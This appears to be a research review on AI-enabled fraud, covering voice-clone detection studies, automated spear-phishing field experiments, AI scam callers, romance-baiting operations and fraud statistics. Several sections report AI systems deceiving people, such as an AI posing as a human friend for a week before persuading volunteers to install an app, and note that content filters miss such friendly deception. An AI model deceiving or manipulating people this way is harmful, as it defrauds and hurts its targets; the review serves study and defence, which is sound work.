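In almost all of these studies, researchers tell people to look for fakes. The warning makes people pay attention, so the results probably overestimate how many fakes they would notice in ordinary life. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British test in which only some viewers were warned. Unwarned viewers who saw only genuine videos reported something unusual almost as often as those whose set included a fake. When other viewers had to find the fake among five videos, 21.6% succeeded, compared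 with the 20% expected from random guessing.

More detailed warnings seem to add little once people are already listening for fakes. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found, in a study of 529 listeners, that hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved results only slightly. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) told some of its 47 listeners that the recordings came from a hostile attacker and others that they came from a promising new technology. The description had no overall effect on accuracy, but both groups had been told to mark anything that sounded artificial, unlike people answering an ordinary phone call.

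Distraction may make people worse at recognising cloned voices by less than one would expect. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to newsreaders, and the task did not generally make them worse at recognising the cloned ones. Watching related news footage made them better. However, a frightened parent who believes their child is in trouble is under a very different kind of strain, which an experiment could not ethically reproduce.

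Knowing the person being imitated could make a fake easier or harder to spot. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested only unfamiliar voices, and suggests that partners and close friends might be harder to fool because they know the real voice so well. Yet in one of the studies that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. In a small video test in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), 24 viewers accepted as real 31.9% of the fakes of famous people they knew, compared with 26.7% of all fakes. Recognising someone may make people less wary. But people usually know a spouse far better than a professor or a celebrity, so these results don't settle how well a clone would fool a close relative.

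Barrington and colleagues' test differs from a real scam call most in sound quality. They played high-quality recordings, but a traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz (*Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings*, 2026). This removes much of the fine detail in speech, including some of the flaws that reveal a clone. In *SONAR* (2025), a detector's equal error rate rose from about 6% to nearly 50% as the higher frequencies were gradually removed, although the worst result came from sound with even less detail than a telephone carries. People probably lose clues on the phone too, and they may blame a bad line for a strange voice.

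Even a perfectly realistic test of recognition would not measure how many people a fraudster could deceive. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a caller who impersonated a Ferrari executive and failed because the recipient, who did not have to identify the voice as synthetic, asked about something only the real executive would know. Conversely, someone might find a voice slightly odd and still do what the caller asks, so researchers need separate experiments to measure how often people comply with scam calls.

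### Doubting genuine recordings

Fakes can also harm people by making them doubt what is real. If the change between the two listening games carried over to ordinary calls, people would wrongly suspect about 850 more of the 9,900 genuine calls in the earlier example. Some of those calls would be from a bank reporting a theft or a relative who needed help.

A person caught on tape could also benefit if they can plausibly dismiss the true recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that, where a fake is plausible, anyone interpreting a voice recording should consider whether the speech is synthetic, as well as whether the speaker is the suspect or somebody else. An unreliable detector, especially one that labels most cleaned-up recordings as fake, could make a false denial more convincing.

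The evidence that trust is falling is weaker than the argument that it could fall. Of the studies here, only Müller and Choong's compares results over time, and its two tests used different genuine recordings. Most of the others found the opposite bias: people accepted genuine material more readily than they caught fakes. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) found this bias among 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners, who were right 59% of the time overall. Shykula and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same direction for generated video.

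Participants in these studies also had nothing at stake when they judged the clips. None of the studies tested whether a politician who denies a genuine recording is more likely to be believed now that convincing fakes exist. Testing that would require playing people a real, damaging recording, randomly varying whether the speaker dismisses it as AI-generated, and comparing the effect with that of an ordinary denial.

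## Testing automated phishing emails

Phishing is easier to test realistically than a faked voice or video. Researchers can send a simulated phishing email to thousands of employees, who receive it among their ordinary emails, and count how many click the link. Many organisations already send such emails to train their staff, so researchers can add their own to an existing exercise.

### A field experiment with university staff

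*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of automated spear phishing, which targeted 7,741 employees at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The system searched the web for each person's email address, summarised the results in a profile, and wrote an email to match it. People checked the finished emails only for offensive or harmful content, and removed four.

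The searches found public information about 4,010 employees. The researchers randomly chose 100 of them to receive emails written by hand. A senior researcher with phishing expertise spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing the email. Another 600 received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message based on an earlier training exercise or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. The other 3,310 received automated spear-phishing emails. Employees for whom the searches found no public information all received a generic email.

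| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate (delivered emails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper divides clicks by emails sent to get its 10.0% rate for automated spear phishing, but by emails delivered to get the other three rates.

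Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated personalisation almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures compare different groups, because everyone who received spear phishing had information about them online, while most recipients of generic emails did not. Employees with public information were also more likely than other employees to click on generic emails (32 of 547, or 5.9%, did so). Among employees with public information, the click rate for automated spear phishing was about 1.8 times the rate for generic emails, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.25 to 2.5.

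Some of that increase may come from the topics of the emails. The personalised ones were mostly about academic matters, such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password or a survey. Topic can have a large effect on click rates. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes a test on 7,225 students in which an email with a threat about course registration got a click rate of 37.3%, against an average of 13.3% across all the emails.

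Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, found the same at an American university. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails from the same three briefs, and 9,129 employees each received one. About 21% clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, but fewer than 5% clicked on a job offer, whoever had written it. Overall, 12.2% clicked on the AI's emails and 10.9% on the professional's. To isolate the effect of personal details, researchers would have to send the same invitation with and without them. Even so, the gain at Braunschweig was about 4.5 percentage points, far more than the 0.4 points that personal data added in political conversations.

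### Why the most visible people clicked least

Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the system wrote about them. The last column below combines the results for the two generic emails.

| Profile | Automated spear phishing | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Personalisation barely raised the click rate among people with long profiles. They clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have been more careful in general, though each generic click rate is based on only 10 to 12 clicks.

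The researchers' explanation is that the model used long profiles badly. When it had only a few facts, it repeated them, but when it had many, it paraphrased and strayed from the person's actual work. Their measurements support this only weakly. A typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one, a very small difference compared with the halving of the click rate.

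Errors may also have played a part. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers, who knew the emails were phishing. When an email mentioned only the workplace, 31.9% said they would click. This rose to 43.0% when the email also mentioned their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. However, a third of their comments about personal details were negative, often because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant objected to a request for lesson plans because they didn't write any.

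Those workers had supplied the details themselves, whereas a web search can confuse two people with the same name, and a longer profile can contain more mistakes. Some of the long profiles at Braunschweig may have been long because they mixed several people together. A better model would make fewer of these errors, so a lot of online information about a target may stop being a disadvantage for the attacker.

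### Why a smaller test found 54%

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher click rates among 101 people. The rate was 54% for both automated emails and an email written by human experts, 56% for automated emails that a person could correct, and 12% for an adapted spam email.

Recruitment and warnings probably explain much of the gap. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, paid them $5, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", so they had a reason to open what arrived. The staff at Braunschweig had not volunteered, and a week before the phishing exercise the university warned them all about it and told them to delete suspicious emails. These differences should affect every kind of email, and even the spam email sent to the volunteers did about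 three times as well as the generic emails at Braunschweig, although its 12% represents only three people.

Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models from 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small models that could run on a single graphics card. Heiding's volunteers had also stated their university and field, which made them easier to find online, whereas Czybik and colleagues started with only an email address. The groups were small, so the 54% has a wide interval, from about 35% to 71%, but even the low end is far above 10%. The Braunschweig result is the better guide to a workplace that has just had a warning. Staff would probably click more often if they had no warning or if attackers used better models.

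The tie between AI and human experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for either could have been more than 25 percentage points higher. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. In 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' email, a formatting mistake turned a large block of text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received a correct copy. At Braunschweig, where the human expert wrote to each person individually, the expert got more than twice as many clicks as the AI.

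Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) says "we are seeing" click rates of 54% with AI, compared with roughly 12% for traditional phishing. These figures match those of Heiding and colleagues so closely that they probably come from the same 101 volunteers rather than from real attacks. The test dates from 2024, when the preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reported the same results.

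Heiding also worked with Reuters to test phishing emails on older people. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of 108 American volunteers clicked on emails written by five chatbots. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, but about a dozen clicks are too few to rank the chatbots. The test also included no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made older people more likely to click.

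AI may have caught up with human experts at phishing. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* describes tests by Hoxhunt, a company that runs phishing simulations for its customers. In these tests, AI was 31% less effective than human experts in 2023, 10% less effective in 2024, and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits if customers believe the threat is growing, and its director of content marketing co-wrote its latest report, Baker and Cartier's *2026 Phishing Trends Report*. SecurityWeek's article gives no click rates or group sizes for these comparisons, so the results are a reason to run an independent test with current models, but they are not reliable evidence.

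### What a click costs

The cost of writing can be turned into a cost per click:

**cost per click = cost per email ÷ share of emails sent that get a click**

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on searches and computing to produce 4,010 emails, or $0.03 each. At a click rate of 10%, each click would cost $0.30. Their human expert took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails that got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, each of those clicks costs about $17. At the global average of $2.25, which Heiding and colleagues also use, each costs about $1.10. AI therefore saves much less per click where wages are low.

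Generic phishing may still be the cheapest option. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs about one cent. With that included, automated spear phishing costs $0.40 per click, while a generic email with no writing cost would come to about $0.19 per click among the same employees. An attacker with unlimited addresses would do better to send more generic emails. Personalisation makes more sense when targets are limited, as they are inside one organisation. There, the extra three cents per email buys additional clicks at about $0.65 each.

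Whether that is worth paying depends on how many clicks lead to money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. They assumed that each success brings in $136 and that building the system costs $16,120. The last column repeats their calculation with the click rate from Braunschweig.

| Share of clicks that bring in money | Targets needed to break even at a 54% click rate | At a 10% click rate |
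|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never breaks even |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | About 69,000 |
| 7.9% | 2,832 | About 16,000 |

These figures assume labour at the global average wage. The estimated profitability of AI phishing depends heavily on a click rate measured in a few dozen volunteers. An attacker who copied an existing system would avoid most of the initial cost.

### Before and after the click

A click rate doesn't show whether an email would have reached the inbox. The university at Braunschweig exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter. When the researchers tested the filter on their attacks, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, which suggests that the text contained little that the filter could detect. But filters can also use information about the sender, and the researchers note that the sender names they reused could have exposed the campaign. Over 60 days, about 5% of real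 phishing attempts got past the automatic filters at the university that Bethany and colleagues studied.

AI may also improve phishing filters. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate could be around 15%, which would make the filter unusable because nearly all email is genuine.

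A person who clicks a phishing link still has to do something harmful, such as entering data. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of those who clicked went on to enter data. The share was about half for the supervisor's email and less than a quarter for the job offer. NCC Group, a security consultancy, similarly found that its simulated campaigns captured about half as many passwords and other credentials as clicks.

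Fewer people lose money than click. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study of real phishing pages that predates AI-written phishing, found that at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. For the Braunschweig emails, 1,000 delivered would produce 104 clicks and, at that rate, about eight fraud victims. This is only a rough guide because the two studies involved very different attacks. Nobody has measured whether people who click on a personalised email are more or less likely to complete the later steps.

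The number of employees matters more than the average click rate to an attacker who needs only one employee's password. Suppose that 44% of people who click enter their password, and that employees act independently. In a firm of 50 people, a generic email with a click rate of 5.9% would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one password, and automated spear phishing would have about a 90% chance. In a firm of 500, either would be almost certain to succeed. The firm's other protections would then determine what the attacker could do with the password.

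Personalised emails may also take longer to stop. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, among workers who said they would not click, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest, and more said they would just delete it. Deleting an email protects the recipient, but the security team can't warn others unless someone reports it.

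## Testing AI in scam calls and long deceptive relationships

Researchers can send fake phishing emails to thousands of people because clicking a link does no harm in itself. Scam calls and romance-baiting are much harder to imitate ethically. A call about a kidnapped daughter terrifies the person who answers it, even if nobody collects the ransom. Someone who has grown fond of an invented partner over two months will be hurt to learn the truth. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the success rates they report depend heavily on which substitute they use.

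### Substitutes for a real scam

The easiest method is to show people an example of a scam and ask what they would do. Thousands of people can take part, and researchers can randomly assign different versions to compare callers or stories. But the answers are a poor guide to how many people would really comply. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* asked people about a letter promising a prize, but could not check whether any of them would have rung the number. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), voice phishing examples succeeded 6.6% of the time and phishing emails 48.3%. The email figure is more than four times the click rate for personalised emails at Braunschweig, where staff received them in their real inboxes.

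Role play lets people talk to an AI scam caller without giving away anything real. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) used it to test ViKing, an early automated caller based on GPT-4 Turbo. Each of 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. In one of them, ViKing tried to obtain a password or other confidential detail. Overall, 52% of participants gave it away, including 77% of those who had no warning and 33% of those told that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone.

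The drop from 77% to 33% is more informative than either figure alone, because a secretary is supposed to be helpful and nobody loses anything by revealing an invented password. However, the researchers recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random. The experiment also had no human caller for comparison, so it could not show what AI added.

Researchers can also make a request that seems genuine but is harmless to comply with. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues phoned 3,000 unsuspecting staff at Arizona State University. Recorded messages claimed to come from the tax authority or the university's payroll office and asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The system logged whether someone pressed a digit, but not which one.

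| Step | People | Share of everyone called |
|---|---|---|
| Called | 3,000 | 100% |
| Pressed 1 to continue | 256 | 8.5% |
| Entered at least one digit | 148 | 4.9% |
| Possibly tricked | 111 | 3.7% |

The last row leaves out people who entered digits but later said that the call had not convinced them.

ViKing's 52% and this 3.7% conflict less than they seem to. Most of the university calls reached voicemail, and many people who doubted the message must have hung up before pressing 1. Of the 256 who continued, 43% may have given real digits. Everyone in the role play had already agreed to take the calls, so the 52% corresponds to the compliance step in the harm calculation and leaves out people who would have dropped out earlier by not answering or by hanging up.

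The choice of story made a large difference. Two messages claiming to be from the tax authority possibly tricked 3 of 600 people, while two about withheld pay possibly tricked 52 of 600. A message in a human voice possibly tricked 6 of 300 people, and one in a synthetic voice possibly tricked 2 of 300. These numbers are too small to show whether the voice mattered.

Such experiments are rare, partly because they upset people. Complaints led the ethics committee to suspend the university calls for about 12 hours. Two other studies used live human callers. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, an invented government agency contacted participants by post, email and telephone. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, callers tried 27 scripts on 186 people at a university.

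### Comparing AI and human callers

The largest test of AI voices in scam calls used recordings and a hypothetical question. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults and interviewed 12 people in more depth. Each survey participant heard one recording or read one transcript, assigned at random from 37 versions covering five scams. The versions included six AI voice models and, for comparison, human callers.

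Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for a call in which a cloned voice played a sister in distress. The odds of these answers were 5.3 times as high for that call as for a payment card scam, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for the card scam. A donation request and a fake police call about a grandmother each had about three times the odds of the card scam.

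The 36% includes people who were unsure, many of whom might have hung up or called their sister. If the 37 groups were of similar size, each had about 110 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 45%. Participants had to imagine that a stranger's voice was their sister's. In a real scam, a familiar voice might make them panic and pay, or they might notice that it sounded wrong.

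*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to a real scam call by cloning the voice of a relative or friend and making the call appear to come from that person's number. Participants found the call highly persuasive, especially for a family emergency. But the study had only seven pairs of people, which is enough to describe how such a call feels but too few to estimate how often one would work.

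In ordinary conversation, participants rated the voice model Sesame as human-like as a real person, and in the scam calls they rated some AI voices as highly as the human ones or slightly higher. When a human asked for a donation, 32.6% of listeners said they would or might comply, so much of the 36% for the cloned sister was probably due to the story.

How persuasive participants found the caller was a better predictor of compliance than how human the caller sounded. One reason may be that participants also mistook most human callers for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners were close to chance at distinguishing AI from human readings of scam scripts. A fraudster may therefore gain more from a better story than from a more realistic voice.

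However, the same participants rated the caller's persuasiveness and said whether they would comply. Someone inclined to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive, whatever their real reason for complying. All the ratings were also correlated with one another, so the persuasiveness ratings may partly reflect a general liking for the caller. Testing the explanation would require varying the argument and the voice separately.

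Several interviewees said that AI voices made them more suspicious than the same words in writing, as Heiding and colleagues report. This fits the idea that AI loses some of its advantage in speech. (Four of the paper's eight authors work at Meta, which makes one of the voice models tested.)

A recording also cannot respond to doubts or answer questions. Evidence from live calls with real money at stake comes from legitimate debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues found AI substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay late loans. Bringing in human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. The AI callers were older systems, so current ones might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that callers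 rated equally in a survey would obtain equal amounts of money by phone.

### The cost of a caller

Even if AI is no more persuasive than a person, it could make calls worthwhile that would otherwise cost too much:

**profit per hour = calls per hour × share who comply × gain per victim − hourly cost of the caller**

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a fraudster who hired a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour. Calls with Sesame or ElevenLabs, another voice system, would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, while several of the other models would lose money. Building the system would take an engineer 260 hours, which at $62 an hour would cost $16,120. To recover that, the fraudster would have to run calls around the clock for 226 days with ElevenLabs or 655 days with Sesame.

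Those payback times assume one call at a time. Software can make many calls at once without costing more to build. If 100 lines ran at once and the profit from each didn't fall, ElevenLabs would repay the investment in just over two days.

The wage assumption matters more, because phone scammers can hire callers outside the United States. Heiding, the lead author, has acknowledged that a worker in the Philippines paid $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects this to change in the coming years.

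A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the human caller in the estimate earns $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that the same team used for phishing emails. Calls that lose $27 an hour at that wage must bring in about $7.50 an hour. Paying a worker $2 an hour would then leave a profit of about $5.50 an hour, compared with at most $3 from AI.

On the same assumptions, AI's profit would disappear if compliance were 40% lower than estimated. It could easily be that low, since the survey measured only what people said they would do. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that gangs with cheap labour will replace their callers with AI now. AI may matter more to a fraudster who has no call centre and couldn't make the calls without it.

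### How romance-baiting scams are organised

Romance-baiting requires much more labour than a single call, because workers talk to each victim for weeks. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 to find out how gangs organise this work. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors whom gangs had held in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

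The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker:

| Stage | What happens | Who does it | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical | Low-level workers | Bots send some of the greetings |
| Line | Workers build trust through daily conversation for weeks or months | Low-level workers | Translation, rewriting and draft replies; face swaps in short video calls |
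| Sinker | The victim sees false profits on a fake investment platform and comes under pressure to pay more | Senior specialists | Insiders considered this stage too important to automate |

In one Myanmar division with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. That is about 260 people having repetitive, scripted conversations, which a language model could plausibly take over. The paper's summary applies the 87% to scam labour in general, although it comes only from this division. There is better evidence that different staff handle different stages, since 127 of the 145 insiders described passing victims on to other staff. A gang could therefore automate the early conversations without changing how it takes the money.

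Insiders described AI more as an assistant to workers than as a replacement for them. The researchers began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. One worker said, "I do not speak a single word English". Translation lets each worker approach more people, even if it doesn't make the messages more persuasive.

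None of the insiders described a scam in which AI ran the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to a model. This matches the comparison with callers on $2 an hour. However, the researchers found most interviewees through charities and survivor networks. Interviews like these might miss the most automated operations, which would hold few workers who could escape and describe them.

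Gressel and colleagues found only small trials in which a worker used AI to talk to several victims at once, but more recent reporting suggests that one worker can now handle far more conversations. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, who chatted with more than 100 people at a time. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, using software built on American AI models. That is around 1,700 a day, so most of them can have received little more than a greeting. The records show a large increase in attempts, but because they come from one worker, they cannot show how common this is.

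Gangs still pay people to do some of the work. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a late-October advertisement offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a "model" to work night shifts in Pakistan. It matched the advertisements that gangs use to recruit people for romance-scam video calls. Gangs would have little reason to pay that much if a face swap worked equally well for every call.

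### A week with a human and an AI

To test whether AI could take over the trust-building stage, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat by text with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online and did not know that one of the strangers was an AI. The AI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, remembered earlier conversations and sometimes started the conversation. The human partners came from the lead author's university, had six hours of training and did the task as part of their regular work. Both kinds of partner followed a plan based on real scams but kept the relationship platonic.

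On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. This imitated the point when a fraudster asks a victim to install a fake investment platform, but no money was involved. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human.

Those percentages represent ten people for the AI and four for the human, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 27% to 65% and 7% to 39%. Each volunteer received both requests, so the fairest test uses only those who accepted one and not the other. The difference would then be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, which some volunteers may have found more useful.

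The evidence on trust is stronger. Volunteers gave the AI higher overall trust scores, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 7 times in 1,000 if they trusted both partners equally. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feeling connected. The difference in reliability scores, which covered whether the partner would keep a promise, could have been due to chance. A fraudster benefits from being easy to confide in, but also needs the victim to trust them with money.

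The AI may have won simply by giving people more attention. Most volunteers sent it the majority of their messages, often 70–80%, and one called it "a very good listener". An earlier five-day experiment found that people grew closer to an AI through repeated contact, whether or not it remembered them. A worker handling 100 conversations could not give each person that much attention without help.

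The people the AI was compared with were also not experienced fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues note that real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets. The study is therefore closer to comparing AI with ordinary people than with champion debaters. However, the models were already old by the end of 2026, and newer ones might do better.

Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, citing lack of time or interest. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message or stop replying after two days. The study therefore cannot show how many strangers an AI would draw into a relationship, or whether it could maintain one for several months.

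A study of 22 people is enough to show that an AI can maintain a false identity for a week, at least with some people. A few volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them concluded that their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, compared with the 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. Alternatively, the differences may have been easy enough to notice once people had a reason to compare the two partners, which victims of a real scam don't have.

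### Why a friendly conversation gets past a filter

Gressel and colleagues found that the commercial safeguards they tested did not reliably prevent or detect this kind of deception. A content filter checks messages for signs of harm, such as threats, abuse or an obvious attempt to get money. Messages in the first two stages of a romance-baiting scam may contain none of these signs. It is harmless to ask whether someone slept well, remember their mother's operation or tell them about a holiday.

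Most of the deception is in facts that the text does not reveal. The friend does not exist, and the same worker may be saying similar things to 100 other people. By the time the request for money comes, a senior member of the gang has usually taken over, perhaps without using AI, so the company that supplies the model may see only the friendly part of the conversation. If it blocked every new acquaintance who showed affection and talked about their success, it would also block many genuine friendships.

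## Reading reports of real fraud and influence campaigns

Experiments measure what AI can do under controlled conditions, but not how much criminals and governments already use it. The evidence for that comes from police statistics, company reports and news stories. These are harder to interpret, because real victims have no control group. Four questions help with any such report:

- Who counted the cases, and what did they count? Complaints, bank payments and survey answers can give very different totals.
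- How did they establish that AI was involved? An AI company's own logs are much better evidence than a victim's guess.
- What would have happened without AI? A fraud that used AI might have succeeded anyway.
- Who gains from a high figure, or from a low one?

### Official fraud figures

The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints related to AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the roughly $21 billion in losses from all the internet crime people reported. The share varies by type of crime:

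| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
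| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

(The first column of losses comes from an FBI brochure. In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.)

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so these percentages don't measure how much fraud uses AI. The label would cover a complaint from someone who lost their savings to a fake fund that claimed to trade using AI, even if people wrote every message. It would leave out a complaint from someone whose online lover was using a chatbot, unless the victim suspected it. Losses to fraud that used AI could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million. Investment fraud may have the largest share partly because "AI" helps sell bogus investments.

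The FBI report goes too far when it concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved. That may well be true, but the report infers it from the gap between the $632 million and total investment fraud losses of more than $8 billion, and frauds that used no AI would produce the same gap.

People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000 in AI-related complaints, compared with $38,500 across all their complaints. Differences in the type of crime could account for much of that gap. Investment fraud, which costs older victims about $208,000 on average, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints at all ages but only 8% of all complaints from older people. The gap is therefore not good evidence that AI triples what a fraudster can take from an older victim.

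Other official bodies record even less about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects fraud reports from American consumers. The FTC (2026) announced that people had reported losing about $16 billion in 2025, 25% more than in 2024. Of that, $3.5 billion went to impostors, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The announcement gives no figure for AI. Losses had begun rising before convincing voice clones and chatbots became widely available, so these tools cannot account for the whole increase. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who attributes the recent jump partly to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

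In Britain, the banks' trade association, UK Finance, collects fraud data from banks and card companies, and counts the accounts or cards affected rather than the people (UK Finance, 2026). According to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, cases of investment fraud rose by 26% in 2025 to 14,893, and losses to romance fraud rose by 23% to £39.2 million. Ruth Ray, UK Finance's managing director of economic crime, told FStech that AI was making investment fraud easier because criminals could write better messages and build websites quickly. That is plausible, but Ray did not say how many cases involved AI, and a bank that sees a payment may not see the conversation that led to it.

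UK Finance also has an interest in who gets blamed for fraud. Its members have to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money, and they repaid 88% of eligible losses in the first year of the current rules. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on social media companies, and the finding that 66% of these scams began online supports that demand. That figure may be accurate, but showing what part AI played would require evidence from the platforms.

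Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes assessments of organised crime instead of an annual count of complaints. Its 2025 assessment described AI as a tool that makes fraud easier to expand. This judgement was based on police intelligence, and the assessment included no count of AI cases to compare with the FBI's.

Adding the American totals together would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. The United States has no official estimate of total scam losses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended creating one, along with a common definition of a scam. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

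### Surveys and forecasts

Many victims never report a fraud, so official figures are too low. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts for this by multiplying the FBI's figures by about seven. Its $6.3 billion for "AI-enabled fraud" is almost exactly seven times the FBI's $893 million. The calculation assumes that victims are equally likely to report every kind of crime, and it treats every complaint that mentions AI as a fraud that AI enabled. The press release also adds the $6.3 billion to other losses, although the FBI had already counted the same complaints under investment fraud, extortion and other categories.

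Surveys find victims who never complained to the police, but respondents' answers depend on what they think happened to them. In 2023, the security company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 people in seven countries and reported that 10% said they had personally experienced an AI voice scam. Most of that 10% said they had lost money. If the same share applied to the United States, about 26 million adults would have experienced one. In 2025, the FBI received 626 AI-related complaints about romance and confidence fraud, the category that includes calls from a supposed relative in distress.

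Underreporting by a factor of seven would not come close to explaining that gap. The survey covered any past experience and the FBI covered one year, but that difference doesn't explain it either. More likely, people who had received a suspicious call said it was AI without any way of knowing. In the experiments on cloned voices, listeners were unreliable even when they were trying to spot fakes. McAfee sells protection against scams, so it had little reason to question a high number.

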